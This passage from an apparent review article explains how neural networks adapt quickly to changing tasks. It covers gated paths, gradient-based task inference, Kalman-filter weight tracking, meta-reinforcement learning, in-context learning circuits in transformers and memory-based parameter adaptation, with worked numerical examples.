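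In the early blocks, the network relearns its weights after every switch and reaches a low error only toward the end of the block. After several switches, each matrix matches one of the two tasks. From then on, the weights hardly change, the network switches tasks by changing its gates, and the error falls faster after each new switch. Sandbrink and colleagues call this the flexible regime. The same model trained without the penalties and with equal timescales stayed in what they call the forgetful regime, in which both matrices adapt to the current task and overwrite what they learned for the previous one.

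### How weights and gates help each other

The researchers reduced the model to a version small enough to follow by hand. Each path has two numbers, w, which give how much of task 1 and how much of task 2 its matrix contains. The right output is (1, 0) in task 1 and (0, 1) in task 2. If e is the right output minus the actual one, then

τ_w × (rate of change of w) = c × e

τ_c × (rate of change of c) = w·e − (effect of the penalties)

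Here τ_w and τ_c are the two timescales, and the reduction is exact when gradients average over many examples. In each path, the gate and the weights thus control each other's rate of change.

Suppose path 1 holds task 1, path 2 holds task 2, and only gate 1 is open. When task 2 begins, the error is (−1, 1). This correctly pushes gate 1 down and gate 2 up, each with a strength of 1. The weights of path 2 do not change at first because gate 2 is closed.

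Now suppose that both paths hold task 1 and both gates are at 0.5. The error is again (−1, 1), but it lowers both gates equally. Neither path holds task 2, so no setting of the gates can produce it, and the weights have to change.

Between these cases the two processes reinforce each other. Once one gate is more open than the other, its path learns more of the current task, and the more the paths differ, the more strongly the error pushes the gates apart at the next task switch. The gates also respond less to errors when the weights are small, so they barely react early in training, when the weights are close to zero.

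### What a switch costs the stored tasks

Even in the flexible regime, gate 1 is still open just after a switch, so path 1 starts to learn task 2 and lose task 1. How much it loses depends on how quickly its gate closes. Sandbrink and colleagues solved this case exactly. Let c now be the difference between the two gates, which goes from 1 to −1 during a complete switch. Let w be the specialization, which measures how much better each path matches its own task than the other path does, with 1 as complete. Dividing the rate of change of c by that of w cancels the error from the equations, and the result is

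w = √(1 − (τ_c/τ_w)(1 − c²)/2)

The loss of specialization is greatest halfway through, when c = 0. With the timescales 0.03 and 1.3, w falls by about 0.6%, to 0.994, compared with 29%, to 0.707, when the timescales are equal. These figures do not depend on the size of the error, which has canceled. At c = −1, w returns to 1, so the specialization recovers if the block lasts long enough for the gates to finish.

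The formula assumes that the paths start out perfectly specialized, and it leaves out a second kind of change, in which both paths drift toward the current task together. This drift matters more when the gates are fast. The ratio of timescales also doesn't account for the extra speed that gates gain in tasks with many dimensions.

### Longer blocks and new combinations

Long blocks help the gated network, as they helped people who learned to sort pictures of trees. Sandbrink and colleagues varied block length while keeping total training time fixed, and longer blocks produced more specialized paths in the network. This is surprising because each block might be expected to undo what the network learned in the one before.

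Their explanation concerns the start of training, when the paths are nearly alike. To a first approximation, returning to the old task reverses every change. A smaller effect remains, and it grows with the square of the block length because a path that is slightly ahead on a task also gets a slightly more open gate. Doubling the length quadruples the gain per pair of blocks and halves the number of pairs, so the paths end up specializing twice as much. The approximation holds only for blocks that are short compared with the timescale of the gates, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

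The researchers also trained a model with three paths on three tasks, A, B and C, and then gave it the sums A + B, A + C and B + C. The flexible model learned these much faster than the forgetful one. Its gates shut off the path that was not needed for each sum and weighted the other two equally, while the stored tasks stayed intact. In a second test, each new task combined some outputs from one old task with some from another. This required a gate for every output of every path, or 18 gates instead of three, and the flexible model again adapted quickly.

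Gates can also emerge without being built in. The researchers trained an ordinary two-layer linear network, giving the second layer a faster learning rate and a penalty on the size of its weights. The second layer came to act as a set of gates that selected between groups of units in the first. It has 200 of the network's 600 weights, so the fast part here differs from the rest in its learning rate and role rather than in being small.

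To test the idea on images, the researchers took a network that already recognized handwritten digits with about 90% accuracy and replaced its last layer with two gated paths. Two tasks used the same pictures. One was to name the digit, and the other used scrambled names, so that, for example, a 3 counted as a 6 and a 4 as a 2. After the first few switches between tasks, the flexible version quickly returned to its original accuracy, whereas the forgetful version had to relearn the names each time. Two tests with pictures of clothing gave similar switching speeds, whether or not the two sets of labels had much in common.

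These simulations mostly measure speed in training time. In the main one, each block has 1,000 small steps, each averaged over 200 examples, so it does not show adaptation from a handful of examples. Another simulation used one example per step and 50 steps per block. The gates still took over the switching, but the researchers report this only qualitatively. The closest comparison with people is also qualitative: the flexible network switched faster with practice, as players of the leaf game did, while the forgetful network got slower.

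### Finding the task by gradient

Once a network's weights are trained, gradient descent can adjust the task variable alone. Hummos and colleagues call this gradient-based inference. During training, the network receives the correct task as an additional input. Afterward, the researchers freeze the weights and withhold the task. The network makes a prediction, and backpropagation carries the prediction error back to the task input.

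A simplified network shows why this can replace Bayes' theorem. It predicts 0.2z₁ + 0.8z₂, where z₁ and z₂ make up the task variable, so its prediction at the neutral setting (0.5, 0.5) is 0.5. If the loss is the squared error divided by 2σ², one gradient step of size 1 from there adds 0.2(x − 0.5)/σ² to z₁ and 0.8(x − 0.5)/σ² to z₂. The difference between them becomes 0.6(x − 0.5)/σ², which equals the evidence in the Bayesian calculation. The method then applies softmax to z₁ and z₂, which gives probabilities whose log odds equal this difference.

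The step is only an approximation, because a real network does not blend its tasks so neatly. Hummos and colleagues either return to the neutral setting before each observation, which gives the evidence from that observation alone, or keep taking smaller steps so that evidence accumulates.

The researchers first tested the method on the stream with means 0.2 and 0.8. A 100-unit LSTM, a recurrent network that carries activity from one input to the next, predicted the next number from the previous five. The one-step values closely resembled the true likelihoods, and the researchers could substitute them into the Bayesian calculation.

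In this test, though, the network with a task input switched no faster than an ordinary LSTM with frozen weights and no task input, which also typically made just one mistake before it adjusted. The reported gains were in accuracy on other data. On the mean that had not appeared in the last training block, the error was 0.30 for the ordinary network and 0.24 for the network with a task input. On means outside the training range, the errors were 0.35 and 0.26. Both gaps are less than two standard errors over 20 runs, so the evidence for them is modest.

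The researchers trained a network to reconstruct images of handwritten digits from a compressed version of each image and the digit's label. To classify a new image, they gave all ten labels equal values, took one gradient step on those values to reduce the reconstruction error, and chose the label whose value rose most.

| Way of finding the digit | Accuracy | Passes through the network |
| --- | --- | --- |
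| One gradient step on the label | 85.5% | 1 |
| Many smaller gradient steps | 88.5% | 50 |
| Trying every label and keeping the best | 91.9% | 10 |
| An ordinary classifier of similar design | 91.4% | 1 |

The single step therefore saves computation but loses some accuracy. On a harder set of color photographs with 100 categories, it reached 18.5%, compared with 21.3% for trying all 100 labels. When the label was added as one more input, the network tended to ignore it, since knowing the category helps little in reconstructing a photograph pixel by pixel. Letting the label multiply the visual information, as a gate does, raised the one-step accuracy from 10.9% to 18.5%. The gradient on a task variable is informative only if the weights have learned to depend on that variable.

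The language test used a small LSTM that predicted the next word. Hummos and colleagues trained it on three collections of text at a time, chosen from ten that included film subtitles, children's stories and Wikipedia, and gave it the identity of the collection as the task input. It learned somewhat faster than a network without this input. At test time, a few words were enough to identify the collection from the gradient.

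On a fourth collection, which was not in its training data, the network initially did worse on average than the ordinary network because its task input was not set correctly. Up to 100 gradient steps on the three task numbers, all using the same batch of about 700 words, then reduced its error.

### Tracking a state that rebuilds the weights

A task variable can also determine the weights directly. *Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking* (Gerson, Routtenberg and colleagues, 2026) presents AURA, a method in which a learned function turns a list of numbers called the latent state into the weights that need to change. The simpler version adds a weighted sum of fixed directions to the original weights, and the latent state supplies the coefficients.

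For each labeled example, AURA runs one step of Kalman filtering, a standard way to track a changing quantity from noisy measurements. It predicts how the state has moved since the last example and increases the state's uncertainty accordingly. It then compares the network's output with the correct label, shifts the state in proportion to the difference, and rebuilds the weights. The shift grows with the state's uncertainty and shrinks with the measurement noise.

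Before deployment, AURA goes through slow meta-learning on recorded streams of shifting data. This training adjusts the function that builds the weights and the rule that predicts the state so that a single update on one example reduces errors on other examples from the same moment.

Gerson and colleagues designed AURA mainly for gradual change but also tested it on abrupt shifts. A classifier for small color photographs suddenly received pictures with a new corruption, such as fog or heavy pixelation, which lasted for 40 updates with 15 labeled pictures each. This happened five times with different corruptions. The state had 500 numbers, and meta-learning had used only gradual mixtures of other corruptions. The table gives the average percentage of pictures the network misclassified.

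| Function from state to weights | Right after the shift | After 150 labels | After 300 labels | After 600 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum of directions | 46.0% | 27.7% | 21.7% | 19.4% |
| The same plus a small neural network | 42.4% | 23.3% | 19.1% | 17.7% |

Most of the recovery came within the first 150 labels, which is far more than the single observation in the two-source problem. The researchers did not compare AURA with ordinary gradient descent in this test, but they did for gradual change. With five labeled pictures per step, AURA misclassified 16% of the corrupted photographs and gradient descent misclassified 29%.

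The filter's assumption of gradual change helps explain the slow recovery. If a single quantity drifts with a variance of 0.01 per step and is measured with a noise variance of 1, a Kalman filter settles into correcting about a tenth of the gap between its estimate and each measurement. After a sudden jump, it therefore needs about 23 measurements to close 90% of the gap. If it detected the jump and raised its uncertainty to a variance of 10, the next measurement alone would close about 91%. Gerson and colleagues propose this kind of remedy, along with detecting the change and resetting the state, for cases where an abrupt shift makes the filter's prediction misleading.

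Their experiments with radio receivers test more directly whether fast adaptation comes from the small state. A network had to recover transmitted bits while the radio channel changed from one frame to the next, with only six labeled signals per frame. Each block of this network has 868 weights. In the noisier of two conditions, the network with a state of 100 numbers got 0.08% of the bits wrong with meta-learning and 18% without it.

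Enlarging the state to 700 numbers, nearly as many as the weights they controlled, cut the error further, to 0.02%. Restricting the state to a few numbers therefore achieved little by itself, and the gain came from what the system had learned in earlier training about the ways good weights vary. On photographs, a larger state helped only up to a point.

### Tasks outside the learned set

The two-source learner can fail when a new task matches neither of its sources. Suppose the active source's mean suddenly becomes 1.4. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a typical observation then provides 54 nats of evidence for the source with mean 0.8, three times as much as a typical observation from that source itself. The learner becomes extremely confident that this source is active and keeps predicting 0.8. To detect the error, it would have to check whether either source explains the data well, which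 is easy here because 1.4 lies six standard deviations from 0.8.

Gradient-based inference can check whether an input is familiar. Hummos and colleagues showed their digit network pictures of clothing and used the largest value in the task variable after one step as a measure of familiarity. A randomly chosen digit scored higher than a randomly chosen piece of clothing 89% of the time, compared with 73% when the measure was an ordinary classifier's confidence. The researchers had first equalized the brightness of the two sets. Without that correction, another method separated them perfectly.

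A network that recognizes a task as unfamiliar still has to learn it. Suppose the gated model has only two paths and is given a third task unrelated to the first two. Neither path's weight matrix encodes any part of the new task, so the error does not push either gate open. The penalty still keeps both gates partly open, so both paths learn the new task slowly, through their weights, and forget some of what they had learned.

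Adding spare paths in advance does not easily solve the problem. When Sandbrink and colleagues gave the model four paths for two tasks, it spread the tasks over all four. A penalty on large weights kept two paths free, but their gates decayed to zero. Under the model's equations, the error produces no update to a path whose gate and weights are both zero, so such a path would not readily learn a new task.

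Another approach adds components when needed. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (Shan, Sun and Duncker, 2025) breaks tasks into phases, such as waiting, seeing a stimulus, remembering it and responding. One system infers the probability of each phase and adds a new phase when no known one fits. A recurrent network has a small set of weights for each phase and combines these sets using the inferred probabilities as gates.

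The researchers trained the system on six laboratory tasks in sequence. It forgot less than networks trained with two established methods for protecting old weights, and it could learn a new combination of familiar phases from a few examples. A new phase still requires learning new weights. The system also receives a task label on every trial, which it sometimes needs. For example, two of the memory tasks look identical until the response, which should go toward the remembered direction in one and away from it in the other, so only the label shows which response is correct.

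All of these systems are small, or adapt only a small part of a larger network, and each has some help identifying its tasks. Hummos and colleagues provide the correct task throughout training, and AURA needs recorded examples of similar shifts beforehand and correct labels afterward. Sandbrink and colleagues' network discovers its tasks without task labels, but in the main experiments it has exactly as many paths as tasks. The network also works best when the tasks are unrelated, and its specialization gradually weakens as they become more alike.

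## Adapting through activity alone: recurrent networks and in-context learning

Gradient-based inference and Kalman filtering adjust a task variable with an algorithm that runs outside the network. A network can also make the adjustment itself if its activity carries information from one input to the next.

The one-weight network shows how. Its output is wx, and after each example with input x and correct output y, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 computes

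w(new) = w + 0.2x(y − wx)

The w in this formula does not have to be a weight. A network with fixed weights can store w in the activity of one unit, receive the last x and y as extra inputs, and compute the formula as it processes each input. It only needs units that can multiply one activity by another, as gates do. But this network would learn exactly as slowly as the original, still needing 17 examples after a switch from 2x to −2x. Moving the learning into activity speeds it up only if the network also has a better update rule.

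### Meta-reinforcement learning

Two groups proposed that ordinary training could find such a rule. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, and Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained recurrent networks on long series of related tasks. The hidden state of a recurrent network is the activity it passes from one step to the next. Hochreiter and colleagues had done something similar in 2001 with a network that received the correct answer to the previous example as an extra input. It learned new functions from the same family faster and faster.

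In reinforcement learning, the network isn't given correct answers, so it receives its own recent history instead. At each step, Wang and colleagues give their network its last action, the reward that followed and, in most tasks, the step number. Duan and colleagues also supply a flag that marks the end of an episode, which is one run through the task. The reward is both an input to the network and the signal that trains the weights. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the input but left the training signal unchanged, performance fell to chance even on the easiest task.

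Training has two loops. The outer loop draws a new task, lets the network act in it for a while, and changes the weights to increase the total reward. The total includes the early steps, so exploring at first can increase it if what the network finds leads to more reward later. In the inner loop, the hidden state changes while the weights stay fixed. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes the weights as changing only once every several episodes, while the hidden state changes at every step.

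The hidden state resets at the start of each task, so the network has to store what is useful for all tasks in its weights and what is specific to the current task in its hidden state. After training, the researchers set the learning rate to zero and test the network on new tasks.

### A bandit task, trial by trial

In a bandit task, named after slot machines, a player repeatedly chooses among several arms that give different rewards. One of Wang and colleagues' tasks had 11 arms and lasted five trials. Nine arms gave a reward of 1, and one target arm, which changed each time the task was played, gave 5. Arm 11 always gave a tenth of the target's number, so a reward of 0.7 meant that arm 7 was the target.

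The trained network chose arm 11 first and then the target on all four remaining trials, which earns 20.55 on average. Trying arms 1 to 10 in order until finding the target earns only 11 on average. The network had learned to accept a low first reward to find out which arm was the target. The task requires little use of the hidden state, though, because the last action and reward are enough to determine the next choice.

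When rewards are unreliable, the network has to remember past outcomes. In another of the tasks, one of two arms gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, and the network was not told which was which. An ideal player only needs to keep a count, adding one when arm 1 gives a reward or arm 2 fails to, and subtracting one otherwise. Each point added triples the odds that arm 1 is the better arm.

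| Trial | Choice | Reward | Count | Probability that arm 1 is better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Arm 1 | Yes | 1 | 75% |
| 2 | Arm 1 | No | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | Arm 1 | No | −1 | 25% |
| 4 | Arm 2 | Yes | −2 | 10% |
| 5 | Arm 2 | Yes | −3 | 4% |
| 6 | Arm 2 | No | −2 | 10% |

After trial 6 the player should stay with arm 2 even though it has just failed. The same failure on the first trial would have been a reason to switch. A network that received only its last action and reward could not distinguish these cases.

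Training for reward favors a hidden state that does the same job as the count, without anyone programming the count into the network. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, proposed that the hidden state acts as a belief about the current task, and several experiments supported this. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), the learned procedure approximates the best possible Bayesian strategy if the network is expressive enough and the outer loop finds the best weights.

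The second condition often fails. When the arms' payoff rates were unrelated, the networks of Wang and colleagues (averaged over the five best of 100 training runs) beat two standard algorithms but did worse than the Gittins index, which is optimal in some bandit problems. In Duan and colleagues' experiments with five arms and 100 choices, the network collected 78.7 rewards on average, against 78.3 for the Gittins index and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 arms and 500 choices, it collected 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. The researchers then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, and it matched that method, so the network could represent a better procedure than reinforcement learning had found.

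The learned procedure also contains assumptions from its training tasks. When the payoff rates of two arms always added to 1, networks trained on such pairs did better than networks trained on arms with unrelated rates, because each outcome gave information about both arms. But this training hurt their performance on arms with unrelated rates.

A count that weighs all past evidence equally adjusts slowly if the arms swap payoff rates. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a network on episodes in which the payoff rates jumped, often in some episodes and rarely in others. With its weights frozen, the network earned more than a learner with the best single learning rate, 0.5. When they fitted a simple learning rule to the network's choices, the estimated learning rate was higher in the episodes with frequent jumps.

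### A theory of the prefrontal cortex

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, proposed that the brain has the same two loops. In the standard account of reward learning, dopamine signals how far a reward differs from what the animal expected, and this signal gradually adjusts synapses. Recordings also show that prefrontal neurons keep track of recent choices and rewards, as if the region ran its own learning procedure. In the proposal, dopamine drives the outer loop, shaping the connections of the prefrontal network over many tasks until the network's activity can learn a new task by itself, which is the inner loop.

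The researchers supported the theory with six simulations. One reproduced an experiment in which a monkey looked at a target on the left or right and got juice for only one side. The rewarded side changed without warning. After the monkey experienced the change on one side, its dopamine response to the other side changed too, before it had any new experience there. The simulated network showed the same effect, which a rule that updates only the value of the chosen target would not produce. The network's activity at the start of each trial showed which side was currently rewarded, and it flipped to the opposite pattern after a single reversal trial. The network had been trained on both versions of the task, so it only had to switch between them.

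The network also solved a version of Harlow's problem with pictures it had never seen, choosing correctly from the second trial on. It had no stored values for these pictures, so it had to connect them with rewards through its activity.

The outer loop's learning rate was 0.00005, several orders of magnitude smaller than the inner-loop rates implied by the network's choices in a task with changing payoffs. The two kinds of rate are not directly comparable, because the outer rate scales changes to thousands of weights, while the inner rate is the fraction of an error by which a single estimate moves.

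Wang and colleagues looked only for broad similarities between simulation and data, so the simulations show that the theory could be right. Stronger evidence comes from *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023), in which Hattori and colleagues trained mice to choose between two options whose payoff rates occasionally reversed. Over many sessions, the mice became better at adjusting from one trial to the next. This improvement required a particular form of synaptic change in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex. Expert mice could still learn from trial to trial without this synaptic change, but they did worse when the researchers inactivated the region.

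This is what the theory predicts if synapses learn slowly and activity learns quickly. The experiment does not show whether other kinds of synaptic change, or changes in other regions, contribute to the fast learning. It also tested experts on a familiar task, so it does not show that activity alone would be enough for a new kind of problem.

### A rule switch after one error

*Adaptive Behavior with Stable Synapses* (Capone and Falorsi, 2024) gives an example of how a network with fixed synapses can adapt to a sudden rule change. A simulated player sees a cue card and two other cards, one that matches the cue in color and one that matches it in shape. The correct choice is at first the color match and later the shape match. The player multiplies each card's color match by one number and its shape match by another, and chooses the card with the higher total. Capone and Falorsi call these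 two numbers virtual weights because they act as weights but are encoded in the activity of other neurons.

Suppose the virtual weights are 1 for color and 0 for shape. The rule changes, the player chooses the color match, and it gets no reward. An ordinary gradient update changes only the weight that contributed to the choice. If it lowers the color weight by 1, both weights are 0 and the next choice is random. Capone and Falorsi's alternative keeps the sum of the weights constant, so the same error lowers the color weight to 0 and raises the shape weight to 1. The next choice is then correct.

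In their simulations, the alternative rule reached a perfect score after one error if its learning rate was high enough, while the ordinary rule stayed near chance at every learning rate. They argue that a real synapse could not easily apply the alternative rule, because it would need information about an input that passes through a different synapse. Neurons that exchange signals do not have this restriction.

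The switch is fast because it relies on the assumption that if one rule is wrong, the other must be right. The researchers built in this assumption, so the example shows that fixed synapses can apply it but not how a brain would acquire it. A computer program that stored the same two numbers as weights and made the same assumption would switch just as quickly.

Their other simulations support this reading. They trained two networks to imitate the steps of gradient-based learning using gain modulation, in which one input multiplies a neuron's response to another. With all connections then fixed, the system learned to reach hidden targets at locations absent from its training. Its results were close to those of the algorithm it imitated, and it also needed many trials per target. In a simpler bandit task, the system often learned more efficiently than the algorithm.

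### What in-context learning is

Suppose a language model or similar network receives the pairs (0, 0.5) and (π/2, 1), followed by the number π, and must predict the corresponding output. If it has trained on many curves of the form A sin(x + φ), the two pairs are enough to determine the answer. The first gives A sin φ = 0.5 and the second gives A cos φ = 1, so the output at x = π is −A sin φ = −0.5. A different pair of examples would require a different answer from the same weights. Using the examples to find the answer, without changing the weights, is called in-context learning, and the list of examples is called the prompt.

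Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *Predictability Shapes Adaptation*, used this family of curves with ten examples per prompt, sometimes with added noise. Durstewitz and colleagues describe similar experiments by Garg and others, who tested networks on functions that had not appeared in training.

Most of this research uses transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer keeps the whole prompt available instead of compressing it into one hidden state. Its attention layers compare each position with earlier ones and combine information from those that match. Its feedforward layers process each position separately. Researchers disagree about how these layers together produce an answer like −0.5.

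### Gradient descent inside the layers

Von Oswald and colleagues showed that an attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent. Take a linear model with weights w that start at zero, and a prompt with example inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, one step with learning rate r gives

w = r(y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + …)

The model's prediction for a new input x is then

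w·x = r(y₁(x₁·x) + y₂(x₂·x) + …)

The second line doesn't require w. It compares the new input with each example input, multiplies each result by that example's output, and adds everything up. An attention layer does the same if it uses the raw products of its comparisons.

With the examples (1, −2) and (2, −4) and r = 0.2, the first formula gives w = 0.2 × (−2 − 8) = −2. A single layer has identified the task −2x, and its fixed weights needed to contain only the procedure. Further layers can repeat the step on any remaining error.

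The construction shows what transformers could do, and experiments with small trained transformers found similar computations. Durstewitz and colleagues doubt that it explains in-context learning in large language models, because the proofs depend on assumptions about the weights that real models do not meet, and because in-context learning and gradient descent produce different outputs. Harder tasks may also need millions of gradient descent steps, which would not fit into a limited number of layers.

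This last objection does not apply to easy problems. A few steps are enough when each one uses all the examples and the learning rate suits them, as with −2x. Training can also adapt the steps to the type of problem, so a layer may accomplish more than a plain gradient step. But the mismatch in outputs is hard to dismiss, since the same procedure would give the same answers.

### Retrieval of similar examples

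Durstewitz and colleagues find it more plausible that the network looks up similar examples, much as a memory can return a whole pattern from part of it. To predict the output for a new input, it would average the outputs of the most similar inputs in the prompt.

In the sine example, simple retrieval gives the wrong answer at π. The nearest example is π/2, whose output is 1, but the correct answer is −0.5. With ten examples spread over the whole range, one is usually close to the query and the error is much smaller. Retrieval therefore works well when the prompt includes examples near the query, but it cannot by itself extend a pattern beyond its examples.

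A circuit called an induction head suits tasks with a limited set of inputs, such as predicting the next letter in a sequence. In the sequence A B A C A B A, the letter A has been followed by B twice and by C once, so a good prediction is B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. The induction head computes this in two steps. The first attention layer records at each position which letter came before it. The second finds the positions whose recorded letter matches the current one and averages the letters there. The circuit works for any sequence of this kind, including one whose probabilities did not appear in training.

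### Selection among learned tasks

A network that has learned a fixed set of tasks can use the prompt as evidence about which one applies, as the Bayesian learner with two sources did. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found both a circuit for this and an induction head in the same type of small transformer.

Researchers trained two-layer transformers to predict the next item in sequences made from ten possible items. Each sequence came from a Markov chain, a table that gives the probability of each possible next item given the current one. They generated K such tables before training and used the same ones throughout. A network could estimate the probabilities from the current sequence, or memorize all K tables and work out which one had produced the sequence.

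A network that has memorized the tables needs less context, because choosing among 64 known tables takes only six bits of information, while estimating a table from scratch means estimating 90 independent probabilities. But a network that relies on memorized tables does badly on a new one.

The memorizing circuit turns each pair of neighboring items into a code, averages the codes over the whole sequence, and uses the average to select a stored table. Gibson and colleagues call the average a task vector. To test its role, they gave a network a sequence from one chain but replaced its task vector with one from another chain. The network then predicted according to the second chain.

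The task vector resembles the task variables that researchers deliberately build into networks, but it arose in training. It is a short summary of a long sequence, which fits the argument that a context has to be small to work quickly because changing many parameters is slow. An induction head keeps no such summary and looks back at the sequence itself, yet it also adapts without weight updates.

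Both circuits average over the whole sequence, in which the chain never changed. If the chain did change, they would adjust slowly, like the two-source learner that assumes no switch can occur.

### How the diversity of tasks decides

Which circuit a network used depended on how many chains it was trained on. With up to about 94 chains, networks memorized them. With more, they suddenly developed an induction head and could handle new chains. Networks trained on between about 94 and roughly 7,000 chains eventually memorized them anyway and lost much of this ability, while those trained on more than 7,000 should keep it indefinitely. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, and a second method gave about 5,000.

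The researchers explain the lower threshold as a race between two circuits, an induction head and one that memorizes the chains. The induction head takes about as much training to form however many chains there are, while memorizing takes longer with more chains. The circuit that predicts better early on gains more influence over the output, which weakens the training signals to the other. When the researchers slowed the formation of the induction head, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorizing by telling the network which chain was in use, the threshold rose tenfold. Near the threshold, networks that differed only in their random starting weights ended up with different circuits. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* also attributes the switch to largely independent circuits that learn at different speeds.

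The upper threshold seems to reflect limited capacity. A simplified model of the memorizing circuit could handle a tenth as many chains with one fewer layer in the part that turns the task vector into predictions.

Task vectors can also work for tasks the network has not memorized. When the vector had about 100 numbers, enough for the full table of probabilities, and the training chains were diverse enough, the simplified model handled new chains as well as an induction head would. The three accounts therefore overlap, and the same network can move from one procedure to another. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) concludes that in-context learning is a mixture of algorithms, and that general claims about it may not be possible. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi and colleagues found that networks learning to infer a task from examples went through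 several phases, each with its own circuit.

These are small networks trained on artificial data, and the thresholds would be different for a large language model. The effect of diversity may be more general. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026, *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*) compared 530 people with transformers and found that varied examples encouraged both to apply a rule from context, while repeated examples encouraged both to recall stored answers. People also benefited from seeing the varied examples early in training, but transformers did not.

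### Robots

A robot that steps onto ice or loses a motor may fall over before it has time to retrain. In 2019, OpenAI trained a recurrent network in simulation to turn a Rubik's cube with one robot hand, gradually widening the variation in the simulated physics, including friction and the size of the cube. The network then controlled a real hand with its weights fixed. To test for adaptation, the researchers had a simulated hand flip a cube repeatedly, and at certain points they erased the network's hidden state, changed the physics or disabled a joint. The hand slowed down after each change, then sped up again over the following flips.

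Rapid Motor Adaptation, a 2021 method by Ashish Kumar and colleagues, used a separate task variable to control a four-legged walking robot. During simulated training, the controller received eight numbers that summarized conditions such as friction, the load on the robot and the strength of its motors. A real robot cannot measure these numbers directly, so a second network then learned to estimate them from the robot's last half second of movement. When the robot stepped onto a slippery surface or picked up a heavy load, the new estimate changed the robot's gait within a fraction of a second.

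Capone and Falorsi applied their method to a simulated four-legged robot with eight motors. They first trained it to walk in four directions. A network with fixed weights then chose among these movements and learned through its activity to reach targets at new locations. Only the target's location changed, and the robot needed repeated trials to find it. Rapid Motor Adaptation is much faster, partly because every movement gives it information about the ground and the load, whereas a robot looking for a hidden target learns little until it happens to come close.

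### What the outer loop costs

All of these systems adapt quickly because of slow training beforehand.

| System | Slow training | Evidence used afterward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent network on two-armed bandits (Wang and colleagues) | 20,000 episodes of 100 trials | Up to 100 trials |
| Transformer on sine curves (Ku and colleagues) | 6.4 million prompts of 10 examples | 10 examples |
| Walking robot (Rapid Motor Adaptation) | More than a billion simulated steps | Half a second of movement |

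Less training than the researchers used might have been enough, but the amounts are very large compared with what the networks later had to infer. A sine curve in this family has only two unknown numbers, yet the transformer was trained on 64 million examples.

Suppose that adjusting to each new curve would take 1,000 examples through weight updates and 10 through context. Counting its training examples, the transformer would use fewer examples in total only after about 65,000 shifts. This comparison is unfair to the transformer if a simulator can easily generate the training data while each example after a shift comes from a patient or a damaged robot. It is about right if both kinds of example are equally hard to get.

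The outer loop is also unreliable. On the picture version of Harlow's problem, 43% of Wang and colleagues' training runs reached the best possible performance with the better of two network designs and the best settings, and 26% did with the other design. Harlow's monkeys needed 344 pairs of objects, while the researchers judged these networks at the 100,000th episode. However, the networks also had to learn to see, which the monkeys could already do.

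Long training does not help if the tasks never change. Ku and colleagues varied how much the sine curve changed from one training step to the next. The networks relied on the examples in the prompt when the curve changed a lot, but when it hardly changed, they stored it in their weights and largely ignored the prompt, which would leave them stuck with the old curve after a shift. Noisy examples also made them rely less on the prompt. In a second task with images and labels, networks could keep relying on the prompt even when the correct labels never changed, as long as the labels in the prompt were always right.

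More training can remove the ability to adapt through context. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers that learned to use context and later switched to a hybrid strategy that drew on both the weights and the context. Between the two thresholds, Gibson and colleagues' transformers lost their ability in a similar way, because memorizing the training chains reduced their loss further. An outer loop that rewards performance only on a fixed set of tasks need not preserve the ability to adapt to others.

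## Methods between context and weights: stored examples, fast weights and test-time updates

Context takes effect immediately and is temporary, and weight updates are usually slow and lasting. But a method can also change weights for only a single prediction, or turn one document into a lasting weight change without any gradient step. Methods therefore fall on a scale from context to weights, depending on what they change, how much evidence the change needs, and how long it lasts.

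### Looking up similar cases

Episodic reinforcement learning stores past experience and uses it directly to choose actions. In Neural Episodic Control, a 2017 system by Pritzel and colleagues, a network turns each situation into a key, a list of numbers that is similar for similar situations. The system stores each key with an estimate of the reward that followed the action it took. In a new situation, it finds the nearest stored keys for each possible action and averages their reward estimates, weighting closer keys more heavily.

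Suppose the system has tried an action in two similar situations, earning 10 points in one at distance 1 from the current situation and nothing in one at distance 2. If each memory is weighted by one over its squared distance, the weights are 1 and 1/4, and the weighted average gives an estimate of 8 points. A single new experience can change the next decision, because storing it does not change the other entries. But the keys still come from a network that learns slowly.

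*Memory-based Parameter Adaptation* (Sprechmann, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2018) uses stored examples to change a network's weights temporarily. The system trains an ordinary network and also fills a memory with keys and correct answers. For each new input, it retrieves the nearest stored examples and takes a few gradient steps on the network's output layers to fit them, with a penalty for moving far from the trained weights. It answers using the adapted weights, then discards the change.

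The one-weight network shows how this differs from a lookup. Suppose its trained weight is 2, the memory holds the examples (1, −2) and (2, −4), and the new input is 3. A lookup that averages the stored answers, weighted by closeness to the new input, gives −3.6. Fitting the weight to the two examples moves it to −2 in a single gradient step of the right size. The network then outputs −6, which is correct, and the weight returns to 2. Sprechmann and colleagues describe attention as the simpler case in which the system fits only a constant to the neighbors.

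Because the weight change lasts for one prediction, the learning rate can be far higher than in ordinary training. Large steps fail in the sign-flip model because each one adds errors that affect all later inputs, whereas here the changed weights are not used for later inputs.

Sprechmann and colleagues trained a network on 20 scrambled-digit tasks, one after another. The network forgot earlier tasks, but a few gradient steps on retrieved examples recovered them. The method required no information about which task was current or when the task changed. It outperformed elastic weight consolidation, a standard penalty on changes to important weights, except when it stored only 100 examples per task.

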